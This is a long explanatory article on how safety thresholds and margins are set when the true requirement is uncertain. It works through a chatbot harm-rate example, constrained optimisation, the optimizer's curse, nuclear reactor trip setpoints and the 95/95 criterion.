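# How safety thresholds are estimated when the true requirement is uncertain

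## What a safety threshold stands for

A safety threshold is a number that a system must not pass, such as the highest pressure allowed in a reactor, the highest daily dose of a chemical, or the largest share of harmful answers from a chatbot. Regulators and engineers use thresholds because "safe enough" is too vague to check. The threshold stands for the level of risk that the system must stay under to avoid unacceptable harm. Usually nobody knows that level exactly, so people estimate it from experiments, accident records, surveys or expert judgement, and the estimate can be wrong.

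### From the requirement to the actual risk

Four quantities are easy to confuse. The *true requirement* is the level of risk or harm that the system must not exceed. The *estimated limit* is the value people use in its place. The *operating threshold* is the setting at which the system or its operator acts, such as the pressure at which a reactor shuts itself down. The *actual risk* is the harm that the running system causes, or the chance of that harm. Careful operators leave a *margin* between the estimated limit and the operating threshold. A *breach* occurs when the actual risk exceeds the true requirement, whether or not the system stays within the estimated limit.

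American nuclear law gives two of these separate names. The federal rule on reactor licences, eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, defines a safety limit as a bound on an important process variable that protects the physical barriers holding back radioactivity. A plant that passes the limit must shut down and may not restart until the regulator agrees. The rule separately requires the operator to set each automatic protective device so that it corrects the problem before the plant reaches the safety limit. The safety limit is an estimated limit, and the device setting is an operating threshold. The safety limit comes from the safety analysis. In an example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), if the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1325 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), the licence will impose a limit of 1325 psig. The analysis can only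 approximate the pressure at which that particular plant's barriers would actually give way.

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant, and the true requirement is at most 10 seriously harmful answers per 10,000. The company can only estimate this limit, and its estimate is 10.6. A filter scores every answer for harm and blocks those above a cut-off. The company sets the cut-off so that 8 harmful answers per 10,000 still get through in its tests. That cut-off is the operating threshold, and the gap between 8 and 10.6 is the margin. Real users behave differently from the tests, and the assistant gives them 10.3 harmful answers per 10,000. That rate is within the estimated limit but breaches the true requirement.

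A real safety benchmark for chatbots, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, uses the rate of 10 per 10,000. According to *AILuminate* (2025), its top grade, "Excellent", requires that at most 0.1% of answers violate the benchmark's standard. The stated reason for this limit is that no system then met it, so it would encourage progress. The lower grades compare a system with a reference score from the two best small, relatively open models, so their thresholds change as those models improve. Both methods are sensible for a benchmark, but neither starts from an estimate of how much harm users can bear, so a buyer who reads "Excellent" as "below the tolerable level of harm" is making their own inference.

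### Three kinds of doubt

The company does not know the requirement, so it estimates it by asking 100 randomly chosen users for the highest rate of harmful answers they would accept. Suppose the true requirement is the average answer that all users would give, which is 10. The sample average is 10.6, and the difference of 0.6 is *estimation error*.

The *standard deviation*, say 5 here, is the typical distance between a single answer and the average. The *standard error* is the typical distance between a sample's average and the whole population's average, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. With 100 users it is 5/√100 = 0.5, and with 400 users it is 0.25. A larger sample reduces only the random part of the error. If the company had surveyed its own staff, and staff were more tolerant than users, a larger survey would have given a more precise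 estimate of the wrong value.

The danger is in overestimating the requirement, so the company may want a number that is probably not too high. It can use a *one-sided confidence bound*, which it calculates by subtracting about 1.65 standard errors from its estimate to get 9.8. In 95% of such surveys, a bound calculated this way will be at or below the true average. For a measured risk, the danger is in underestimating, so the company adds the 1.65 standard errors instead.

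None of this changes the standard deviation of 5, which reflects real disagreement. If the users' answers roughly follow a bell curve around 10, about one user in six would set the limit below 5 harmful answers per 10,000, even if the company surveyed a million people. The *spread* of the requirement includes both this disagreement and differences between settings. A school and a team of security researchers may need different limits for the same assistant. Averaging everyone's answers was a contestable choice. The same difficulty arises in AILuminate's definition of a harmful answer. Its standard is meant for use worldwide, but a multilingual team wrote it in American English and in line with US cultural norms, without a public comment period. MLCommons separately commissioned an Indian organisation, Tattle Civic Tech, to write 1,000 Hindi prompts in each of two categories, hate and sex-related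 crimes, because its main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of the culture.

Published examples often mix limits that are unknown with limits that vary from case to case. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, list cases in which a system cannot know its limit beforehand: a self-driving car on an unseen road or in a country with different traffic laws, or a new drug whose safe dose nobody has established. More trial data will help establish the drug's safe dose, but the foreign traffic law is already known to people who live there and differs only because the country does. Zuo and He treat the limit in all these cases as varying at random, and their algorithm estimates its average. That suits the drug better than the traffic law, because the average of two countries' speed limits is wrong in both countries. The method avoids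 this problem only if the car's description of its situation includes the country it is in.

Even a company that knew the requirement perfectly would still have to find out how its assistant behaves, and here it meets *measurement error*. Say it draws 10,000 answers at random from ordinary use, has people review them, and finds 10 harmful ones. The standard error of such a count is about 3, and the 95% upper bound on the actual rate is about 17 per 10,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 10, the reviewers must find no more than 4. (Alternatively, they could review about 3,000 answers and find none.)

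Meta publishes figures of this sort for Facebook and Instagram. It samples views of content, has reviewers label them, and estimates how many views in 10,000 showed something that broke its rules. Its worked example for nudity is a range of 18 to 20 views per 10,000 at 95% confidence. When violations turn up too rarely in the samples to estimate a range, Meta gives only an upper limit, or one-sided bound, such as no more than 4 views in 10,000 for terrorist propaganda. The range accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes, which Meta may address by using two reviewers and a third to break ties. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says AI tools will help with this measurement from the company's next reports onwards. If such a tool consistently errs in one direction, a larger sample will not correct the error.

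AILuminate lists three main sources of uncertainty in its chatbot safety scores: the choice of test prompts, random variation in a chatbot's answers to the same prompt, and errors by the automatic evaluator that labels those answers. Evaluator error appeared to be the largest. MLCommons built the evaluator to avoid passing harmful answers as harmless. As a result, it flags many harmless answers, and the measured rate of harmful answers is probably higher than the real one. The resulting error band can cover more than one grade. Much of this bias cancels out in the relative grades, because the reference models' scores share it. It does not cancel out in the top grade, which is based on an absolute rate.

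Repeating questions in a test can also make its results look more precise than they are. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, cites work by Miller (2024) on this problem. Standard errors that allow for the repetition can be more than three times as large as the ones developers typically report. A company that asks its assistant 1,000 questions ten times each gets 10,000 answers, but it learns much less than it would from 10,000 separate questions, because answers to the same question tend to be wrong together.

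Asking each question only once has the opposite weakness. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some requests a harmful answer appears only after 10,000 or more attempts. A test with one attempt per request will almost always record such a request as safe, but an assistant with millions of users will eventually produce the harmful answer. The study's measurement also relies on a second threshold. An automatic judge scores each answer, and a score of 0.75 or higher counts as harmful. A different cut-off would give a different rate for the same assistant.

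A rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the mix of requests it was measured on. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* gives a harmless response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29%) for Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, on requests that clearly violated the company's usage policy. That is 124 harmful answers per 10,000 such requests. The requirement in the running example concerns ordinary use, so it can't be compared directly with this figure, which is far higher. If one request in a hundred were of this kind and the others never led to harm, the same behaviour would give just over 1 harmful answer per 10,000 requests.

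### Maximising usefulness under a limit

An assistant that refuses every request gives no harmful answers but is worthless. The company wants the most useful assistant that is still safe enough. This is a problem of *constrained optimisation*, which means maximising one quantity (usefulness) while keeping another (the *cost*, here the rate of harmful answers) within a limit. When the assistant can become more useful only by giving more harmful answers, the best solution lies right at the limit. Errors in the limit therefore matter a great deal, because optimisation uses all the harm the limit allows, including any it allows by mistake.

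A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is the version of this problem for decisions that a system makes step by step. At each step $t$ the system observes a state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$ according to its policy $\pi$. It gains a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, incurs a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$, and moves to a next state that depends on what it did. In the form that Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, start from, the task is

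$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over many runs of the policy, $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less, and $d$ is the limit. For the chat assistant, let the cost be 1 for a seriously harmful answer and 0 for any other. Over a run of 10,000 answers that all count equally ($\gamma = 1$), the true requirement is $d = 10$.

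The formula limits the average cost across runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the formula does not guarantee a cost of at most $d$ on every run, so one batch of 10,000 answers with 14 harmful ones does not prove a breach. Computing the exact average would take infinitely many runs, so researchers estimate it from a finite number, which again introduces measurement error.

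Some papers reverse the inequality. Li and colleagues write the limit as a maximum cost, while Zuo and He write it as a minimum safety score, so that the expected total score must be *at least* the threshold. The two forms are equivalent in the running example, where at most 10 harmful answers per 10,000 is the same as at least 9,990 harmless ones. But a more cautious company would lower the threshold in the first form, say from 10 to 5, and raise it in the second, from 9,990 to 9,995. Readers therefore have to check which form a paper uses before concluding that a "higher threshold" means more or less safety.

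### Why the limit is usually taken as given

In most of this work, the threshold $d$ is given as part of the problem. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) uses the usual definition that a policy is safe if its expected cost is below the safety threshold. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, guided by a reward.) If the threshold was chosen badly, a system can meet this definition and still violate the true requirement.

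Researchers have decent reasons for the habit. A proof that cost stays below $d$ has to take $d$ as given, and it is hard to compare two algorithms held to different limits. The division of labour between setting a limit and checking against it is also older than machine learning. The international guide on measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment (ISO/IEC, 2012) covers items such as a gauge block, a grocery scale or a blood sample, and its procedures apply where someone has already specified the range of permissible values. The user then sets separate acceptance limits for the *measured* values, which can balance the risk of accepting a bad item against the risk of rejecting a good one. The guide treats measurement error thoroughly, but it leaves others to judge whether the permissible range was right.

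Zuo and He claim that "the entire literature" assumes clearly pre-defined thresholds. This fairly describes the theoretical work they review, but it is too sweeping for the field, since Li and colleagues cite several earlier attempts to infer safety constraints from expert demonstrations or human comparisons. Still, even a method that changes the limit during training can rely on a pre-defined one. *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts with a looser limit so that the system can explore, then tightens it step by step to the "pre-given" $d$.

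Published work explains little about where $d$ comes from. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), choosing a cost threshold takes tuning or prior familiarity with the environment. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that a positive threshold encodes an "arbitrary notion" of acceptable risk. The amount of violation an algorithm needs in order to learn anything varies greatly between tasks, so a researcher may well choose whatever threshold makes training work, which turns the definition of what is safe into another setting of the algorithm.

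*SB-TRPO* proposes to demand a cost of exactly zero wherever the real requirement is that something must never happen, such as damage to an expensive robot or a car accident. The argument is good for cases like these because it removes an arbitrary number. It helps the chat company much less, because refusing everything may be the only sure way for the assistant to reach zero, and no finite test could confirm that it had. Even 10,000 answers without a single harmful one leave a 95% upper bound of about 3 per 10,000 on the rate of harmful answers. Somebody also has to decide which answers count as harmful, and with the limit fixed at zero, the strictness of the requirement depends entirely on that decision.

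Li and colleagues treat both the cost measure and the limit as unknown, which is closer to the company's actual situation. An error in either can hide a breach. If the cost measure underestimates harm, the assistant can stay within even a correct limit while giving users more harmful answers than it should.

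## How an error in the threshold becomes a breach, and how a margin guards against it

The chat company in the running example kept a margin of 2.6 harmful answers per 10,000 and still breached its requirement. Its estimated limit was 0.6 too high, and its tests understated the actual rate by 2.3. The two errors added up to 2.9, which is 0.3 more than the margin.

Once the company knows both errors, it can add them and compare the total with the margin. But it has to choose the margin before it knows either error, so it has to work out how likely the total is to exceed the margin.

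### The chance and size of a breach

Let $R$ be the true requirement. The estimated limit is $R + b + e_1$. Here $b$ is the *bias*, the part of the error that would remain however many people the company surveyed, and $e_1$ is the random part, with standard deviation $s_1$. The company makes its assistant as useful as it can while keeping the measured rate of harmful answers at least $m$ below the estimated limit. Since more usefulness brings more harm, it ends up exactly $m$ below. The actual rate then differs from the measured one by a second random error $e_2$, with standard deviation $s_2$, which is positive when the tests understated the harm. The actual risk is therefore

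$$A = R + b + e_1 - m + e_2,$$

and a breach ($A > R$) occurs when $e_1 + e_2 > m - b$. If the two errors are independent and normal (that is, each follows a bell curve), their sum is also normal, with standard deviation $s = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$. This gives

$$P(\text{breach}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{m-b}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The expected size of the breach, counting every case without a breach as zero, is

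$$E = s\,\varphi(z) - (m-b)\,[1-\Phi(z)], \qquad z = \frac{m-b}{s},$$

where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the curve at $z$. Dividing $E$ by the probability gives the average size of the breaches that do occur.

In the running example, suppose $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1.5$ harmful answers per 10,000. The company would get roughly the first value by surveying six users instead of 100, and roughly the second by having reviewers check 40,000 answers. Together they give $s = 2.5$.

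| Margin | Unnoticed bias | Chance of a breach | Mean excess over all cases | Mean excess when a breach occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4.1 | 0 | 5% | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 4.1 | 2 | 20% | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 6.1 | 2 | 5% | 0.05 | 1.0 |

The figure in the first row is 50%, even though both estimates are right on average, because the company has pushed its assistant right up to the limit, and the limit is as likely to be too high as too low. If the limit is too low, the assistant is less useful than it could have been, but that does not help the users of another company whose limit is too high.

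A bias of 2 raises the chance of a breach from 5% to 20% and makes the mean excess about five times as large. The company could not detect this from its own figures, because its calculation still gives 5%.

Collecting more data can make a breach more likely if the method shrinks the margin as data accumulate but leaves the bias in place. Suppose the company always sets its margin at 1.645 times $s$, which would give a 5% chance of a breach if there were no bias. As it gathers data, $s$ and the margin fall, but the bias stays at 2. When $s$ reaches 1, the margin is about 1.6 and the chance of a breach is 64%. When $s$ reaches 0.5, the chance is 99%.

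Without bias, more data reduce the margin, especially data that reduce the larger error. Surveying 100 users instead of six would cut $s_1$ to 0.5 and the 5% margin from 4.1 to 2.6. Quadrupling the reviewers' work to 160,000 answers would cut the margin only to 3.5, because the survey error would still dominate. The company should not calculate a separate margin for each error and add the two. That would give 3.3 + 2.5 = 5.8 instead of 4.1, which is larger than necessary because two independent errors rarely reach their bad extremes together.

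### When the assumptions fail

The formula describes a system that is exactly at its limit, but some systems have *slack*. Suppose the most useful version of the assistant gives only 4 harmful answers per 10,000. The company would then run the same assistant whether it estimated the limit at 8 or at 12, so most errors in estimating the limit would make no difference. A breach would require the tests to understate the rate by more than 6, or four times $s_2$, which has a chance of about 3 in 100,000.

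Errors may also share a cause. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors, then $s^2 = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + 2\rho s_1 s_2$. Suppose the company has overlooked a serious kind of harm. Users who never hear of it will accept a higher rate, and reviewers who aren't looking for it will count fewer harmful answers. Both errors push towards a breach. If the correlation is perfect, $s$ is 3.5, and the margin of 4.1 leaves a 12% chance of a breach instead of 5%. A shared cause can also make much of the error cancel, as it does in AILuminate's relative grades, when a company derives both the limit and the measured rate from the same lenient automatic judge.

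Real errors often have heavier tails than a bell curve, so very large errors are more common. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a standard heavy-tailed curve. If errors follow it with the same standard deviation of 2.5, the margin of 4.1 fails in about 3% of cases, slightly less often than the 5% under the bell curve, because more of the errors are small. But an error of more than 10 has a probability of about 3 in 1,000, compared with 3 in 100,000 under the bell curve. A company that looks only at how often its margin fails could easily miss this higher risk of a very large error.

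If the company assumes nothing about the shape of the errors, it can use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of a breach by $s^2/(s^2 + (m-b)^2)$. To guarantee a chance of at most 5%, it would need a margin of 10.9, which is more than the whole limit of 10. The margin of 4.1 is much smaller because it assumes the errors follow a bell curve.

The formula also treats $R$ as a single number. If users differ in how much harm they can tolerate, a margin for estimation error does not account for that difference.

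### What a margin costs

A margin makes the assistant less useful. The *Lagrange multiplier* of the constrained problem measures this loss as the rate at which the best achievable usefulness rises as the limit loosens. Suppose a filter that lets through $d$ harmful answers per 10,000 blocks 2,000/$d$ harmless ones. At $d = 10$ it blocks 200. Loosening the limit to 11 would block about 18 fewer, and tightening it to 9 would block about 22 more. The multiplier at 10 is the slope at that point, or 20 more harmless answers let through for each additional harmful one allowed.

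Lowering the limit by a margin of 4.1, to 5.9, makes the filter block 339 harmless answers, 139 more than before. Multiplying the margin by the original multiplier of 20 gives an increase of only 82. This estimate is too low because the multiplier rises to about 57 as the limit falls. The company starts with the reductions in harm that block the fewest harmless answers, and each further reduction blocks more. Wherever this pattern holds, the multiplier at the original limit underestimates how many more harmless answers a margin will block. If harm is already below the original limit, the multiplier is zero and a small margin blocks no additional harmless answers.

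The multiplier also gives a way to choose the margin. One more unit of margin costs $\lambda$ harmless answers, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier at the current setting. It reduces the expected excess harm by an amount equal to the chance of a breach. Now let $h$ be the number of harmless answers the company would sacrifice to prevent one harmful answer beyond the requirement. The best margin is the one at which

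$$P(\text{breach}) = \frac{\lambda}{h}.$$

With a margin of 4.1, the chance of a breach is 5% and $\lambda$ is about 57, so this margin is best only if $h$ is around 1,150. If the company put $h$ at 200, its best margin would be about 2.4, and it would breach the requirement in roughly one case in six.

With normal errors, every finite margin leaves some chance of a breach, so choosing a margin means accepting some risk, even for people who reasonably object to trading a safety requirement against convenience. A company that picks 5% out of habit has also picked a value of $h$ without examining it.

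### Choosing the safest-looking version

So far the company has tested only one assistant. In practice it would probably test several versions and keep the one with the lowest measured rate of harm. Suppose it tests ten versions with the same true rate, and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed. The lowest of the ten measurements will on average be 1.54 standard errors below the true rate. With $s_2 = 1.5$, the chosen version will look safer than it is by an average of about 2.3 harmful answers per 10,000.

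Each of the ten measurements is unbiased on its own, but choosing among them introduces a bias. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper, which is the source of the 1.54 figure. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces it along with the figures for two candidates (0.56 standard errors), three (0.85) and four (1.03).

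His notes also contain a short proof that the effect does not depend on bell curves or on equal candidates. Applied to risk, the proof compares the winner, which is the version with the lowest measured risk, with the safest version, which has the lowest actual risk. The winner's actual risk is at least as high as the safest version's, and its measured risk is at least as low. The winner's gap, meaning its actual risk minus its measured risk, is therefore at least as large as the safest version's. Because the measurements are unbiased, the safest version's gap is zero on average, so the winner's is zero or more on average.

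If the company then loosens the winner's filter until the *measured* rate reaches its target, the 2.3 acts as an unnoticed bias. With a margin of 4.1, the chance of a breach rises from 5% to about 20%.

The effect is weaker when the candidates really do differ, since the best one then tends to win on merit. But it fades a good deal more slowly than the original paper reported. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler corrected an error in their simulation of three candidates with equally spaced true values. With a spacing of one standard error, the winner's estimate is too good by 0.54 standard errors, where the original paper had 0.22. With a spacing of two, it is too good by 0.21, where the paper had 0.05.

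Shared errors also weaken this effect. If the company tests all ten versions on the same prompts and those prompts are unusually easy, every version looks safer by a similar amount, which has little influence on which one wins. The prompts still make the winner look safer than it is, but that error would also occur if the company tested only one version.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the system scored them on a small set of test questions and kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. The researchers also scored the results on 600 questions not used for selection. The final selection score overstated accuracy on those 600 questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when selection used 16 questions, and by 1 to 5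 points when it used 256. A company that keeps whichever filter scores best is running the same kind of loop, but the sizes of these errors don't transfer to rates of harmful answers, because the study measured accuracy on tasks such as school mathematics.

Their analysis also shows that a pass mark is enough to produce the curse, even with a single candidate. A version whose actual risk is one standard error above the pass mark passes only if the test understates its risk by more than one standard error, which happens about 16% of the time. When such a version passes, the test has understated its risk by about 1.5 standard errors on average. The more bad versions a company submits to such a test, the more of its approved versions will have passed only because the test understated their risk.

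The obvious remedy is to retest the winner on fresh data. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported improvement, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. In the breach formula, a fresh test removes the part of $b$ that came from selection but leaves $s_2$, so the company still needs a margin. The test stops being fresh if the company rejects a version because of a bad result and sends the next one to the same test, because it is then selecting on that test as well.

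Fresh data are not always enough. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which an analyst fits a straight line to the outcomes of various treatments and picks the treatment with the best predicted result. The line fits well where there are plenty of data but is badly wrong at the far end, where there are few. The analyst picks a treatment at that end, and its actual benefit is zero. Splitting the data in half doesn't help, because both halves have too few data there. A company that predicts a filter's rate of harm from tests at other settings runs this risk, so its fresh test should use the setting it intends to deploy.

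### How reactor engineers set a trip point

Nuclear engineering probably has the most developed practice for setting a margin to allow for measurement error. Engineers use it to choose the *trip setpoint*, the reading at which the protection system automatically shuts the reactor down. The Instrument Society of America began work on a standard for this in the mid-1970s and issued it in 1982.

The calculation starts from the *analytical limit*. According to the plant's safety analysis, shutdown must begin at this value to keep the plant within its safety limit. A pressure sensor can read low, so a trip set exactly at the analytical limit might come too late. Engineers therefore subtract the *channel uncertainty*, the combined error of everything between the coolant and the shutdown signal. The result is the *limiting trip setpoint*. They subtract a further margin to get the *nominal trip setpoint*,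 the value technicians set.

Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2012), written for the company's mPower reactor design, includes a sample calculation for a pressure channel. The channel consists of a pressure transmitter and a digital protection system, and it covers 100 to 1,200 psig, a span of 1,100 psi. The analytical limit is 1,047.0 psig. The engineers list seven sources of error:

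| Source of error | Share of span | psi |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings of the sensor (temperature, humidity, radiation, vibration) | 2.50% | 27.50 |
| Drift between calibrations | 1.25% | 13.75 |
| Tolerance allowed when technicians calibrate | 0.50% | 5.50 |
| Accuracy of the sensor itself | 0.25% | 2.75 |
| Accuracy of the digital system | 0.10% | 1.10 |
| Test equipment | 0.06% | 0.69 |
| Power supply | 0.05% | 0.55 |

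They square these values, add them and take the square root, just as the breach formula does with $s_1$ and $s_2$. The result is 31.4 psi. Simple addition would have given 51.8 psi, so assuming independence lowers the result by about 20 psi. The sensor's surroundings account for about three quarters of the sum of squares. The engineers set that term deliberately high and checked it against the manufacturer's data, rather than measuring it for the example.

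Subtracting the 31.4 psi gives a limiting setpoint of 1,015.6 psig. The engineers then subtract another 55 psi, or 5% of the span, to cover rounding and the assumptions in the calculation. That leaves a nominal setpoint of 960.6 psig. The 55 psi comes from engineering judgement and is considerably larger than the 31.4 psi derived statistically.

Babcock & Wilcox treat their error figures as two standard deviations, so one standard deviation of the whole channel is about 15.7 psi. Using that value, the breach formula gives a channel at the limiting setpoint a 2.3% chance of tripping later than the analytical limit. The nominal setpoint is 5.5 standard deviations from the analytical limit, which gives a chance of about 2 in 100 million. That second figure is unreliable because nobody knows the shape of the errors that far out. The 55 psi between the two setpoints is better understood as protection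 against errors missing from the list of seven.

The example also rests on two stated assumptions, that the channel has no bias and that its errors are independent. Babcock & Wilcox's method is stricter when these assumptions fail. Engineers calibrate away a known bias if they can. If they don't know the direction of a bias, they add its full size on the unsafe side, outside the square root. In the running example, a possible bias of 2 in either direction would raise the margin from 4.1 to 6.1. Engineers also add errors with a common cause together before squaring them.

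A large margin has a drawback here too. The sample plant normally runs at up to 892 psig, which leaves 68.6 psi between normal operation and the trip. If engineers moved the setpoint much lower, ordinary fluctuations would start to cause needless shutdowns. *Best Estimate Methods for Safety Analysis and Trip Assessment* (Morreale, 2008) describes how, as reactors age, the instruments become less certain, operation becomes less steady, and the gap between normal operation and the trip closes. The operator then has to accept needless shutdowns or run the reactor below full power, which is very expensive.

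### Checking that the margin is still there

Instruments can lose accuracy after installation, so technicians periodically test each channel and record the pressure at which it trips. In the sample calculation, they must leave the channel within 5.5 psi of the nominal setpoint, a band called the *as-left tolerance*. The *as-found tolerance* is 15.1 psi either side of the setpoint and covers the drift and other errors that engineers expect between tests. Its limits, 945.5 and 975.7 psig, are the *allowable values*.

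If technicians find the trip point at 963 psig, they leave it alone. At 970 the channel still counts as working, but they recalibrate it. At 980 they declare it inoperable and investigate, even though it would still have tripped 35 psi below the limiting setpoint. They do the same at 940, where the channel would have tripped too early. That error is harmless in itself, but it means the instrument has drifted further than the calculation allowed for, and next time it might drift the other way.

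The as-found tolerance leaves out the large term for the sensor's surroundings, since technicians test under normal conditions. A wider band could hide a failing instrument. According to a footnote in the current American standard, a cautious estimate of error is large when engineers set the margin but small when they test the instrument. The chat company could likewise keep a wide margin for everything that might go wrong, but investigate as soon as the measured rate moved by more than ordinary sampling error.

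This practice came out of failures. In *Proposed Final Revision 3 to Regulatory Guide 1.105*, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1999) warned that improper setpoints could let plants operate outside their licence conditions. The committee traced the problem to differing methods and to confusion over what "allowable value" meant. It also recorded a dispute over which setting was legally binding. The NRC's staff had chosen the allowable value, while the reactor maker Westinghouse argued for the trip setpoint because technicians control that value. All sides agreed that safety was not at stake. Still, Babcock & Wilcox's 2012 report applies the legal term to the allowable value in one place and to the limiting setpoint in another.

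The NRC's present guidance is Revision 4 of Regulatory Guide 1.105, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021). It is optional, since plant operators may propose other methods. It endorses the 2018 edition of the industry standard, and an operator who follows that standard must meet its conditions. The main new condition is that the estimate for each random, independent error must cover 95% of cases with 95% confidence. Earlier editions explained how to combine errors but not how cautious each estimate had to be. If there are too few data for such an estimate, engineers must choose a bounding value, document their reasons and treat the value as if it met the 95/95 criterion. The guidance also makes the as-found tolerance the benchmark for judging whether a channel works.

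The allowance for drift can depend heavily on whether drift in one period is assumed to be independent of drift in the next. Suppose a manufacturer promises that an instrument will drift by at most 0.25% of span in six months, and technicians calibrate it every 24 months. The square-root rule gives 0.5% for the 24 months if the six-month drifts are independent, but the total could reach 1% if the instrument keeps drifting in one direction. The NRC's staff and the industry have argued over which calculation to use. Babcock & Wilcox uses the square root, which would give half the allowance needed for an instrument that drifts steadily.

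### The 95/95 criterion and the 59 runs

The two 95s answer different questions. The first is the share of cases that a bound must cover. The second is how sure the engineers must be that it covers that share, given that they have seen only a sample. If they knew the standard deviation of a normal error exactly, they could take two standard deviations either side and cover just over 95% of cases. If they have estimated it from ten instruments, they need about 3.4, because the sample may have been unusually consistent. (Usage varies. In Morreale's reactor example, the second 95% is a share of the plant's possible starting conditions.)

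Engineers apply the same criterion to computer simulations of accidents. These have many uncertain inputs, and the results need not follow a bell curve. A method that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941 avoids any assumption about the curve. The engineers run the simulation $N$ times with randomly drawn inputs and take the worst result as their bound. Each run has a 95% chance of falling below the 95th percentile, the value that only 5% of all possible results exceed. The chance that all $N$ runs fall below it is $0.95^N$. The worst result is therefore at or above the 95th percentile with probability

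$$1 - 0.95^N.$$

This is 94.9% for 58 runs and 95.15% for 59, so 59 runs are enough, however complicated the simulation is. The chat company's option of reviewing about 3,000 answers and finding none harmful uses the same calculation, with 99.9% in place of the first 95%.

Wilks's method can greatly reduce the number of simulations needed. In Morreale's example, a reactor's steam generators lose their water supply. A full analysis took 1,000 starting conditions with 2,000 simulated accidents each, or two million runs. Wilks's method would need only 59 starting conditions with 59 simulated accidents each, or 3,481 runs, although Morreale recommends keeping the full set of simulated accidents for each starting condition.

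So few runs give only a crude bound. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested the method on a normal distribution, whose 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The worst of 59 runs averaged 2.313 standard deviations above the mean, an overestimate of about 41%. Engineers can get closer to the 95th percentile by running more simulations and discarding the most extreme results. The fourth-worst of 153 runs also meets the 95/95 criterion and overestimates by only about 21%. Hallee and Metzroth recommended this version for their laboratory's safety analyses.

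The selection effect can also occur here. Suppose an analyst dislikes the result of the first 59 runs, does another 59 and reports the lower of the two bounds. The chance that the reported bound is too low is then 9.5% instead of just under 5%. The guarantee also covers only the random inputs, so it doesn't account for errors caused by a physical process missing from the simulation, which would affect all 59 runs.

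### The limit that the method takes as given

The setpoint calculation starts from an analytical limit that someone else has supplied. An anonymous commenter on the draft of Revision 4 complained that the standard's diagram was misleading, because the safety limit and the analytical limit usually concern different physical quantities, and sensors often can't measure the safety limit's quantity directly. In the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021), the staff replied that a safety analysis outside the standard's scope establishes both limits. In the breach formula's terms, the setpoint calculation deals thoroughly with $s_2$, the measurement error, and leaves $s_1$ and $b$ to others. They do allow for modelling error, but the 31.4 psi doesn't include their allowance.

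If the analytical limit in the sample calculation were 50 psi too high, a channel at the limiting setpoint would trip too late about 88% of the time, compared with about 1% at the nominal setpoint. The difference is due entirely to the 55 psi the engineers added on judgement.

Simulations can reduce this kind of error, but they too need a target. In Morreale's example, the safety limit is the water level that leaves the operators 15 minutes to act. Fifty-nine runs can show whether the reactor will trip in time to give them those 15 minutes, but not whether 15 minutes is long enough for operators during an accident.

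## Choosing the acceptable level of risk when sources disagree

Engineers can partly establish the 15 minutes in Morreale's reactor example by timing operators in a simulator, but someone must still judge how small the chance of running out of time has to be. Every safety limit contains a judgement like that. People have tried to make it by looking at the risks the public already runs, asking the public what it would accept, matching an existing system, weighing costs against benefits, and requiring the risk to be cut as far as is reasonable.

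### What people do and what they say

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using historical records to estimate the acceptable level of risk. He argued that, through trial, error and correction, society had reached acceptable balances between the benefits of technologies and the deaths they cause. The procedure is to count the deaths from an established technology, relate them to its benefit, and hold a new technology to the same ratio. By Starr's count, conventional electricity caused about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station. A nuclear station of that size would meet the standard if it were expected to cause fewer deaths.

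Starr's method assumes that people knew about the risks and could have refused them, so it counts deaths as accepted even among people who had no say in where a power station was built. Starr acknowledged that authorities and dogma affect which involuntary risks the public accepts. Its advantage is that it uses real choices, whereas people face no consequences for their answers to a questionnaire.

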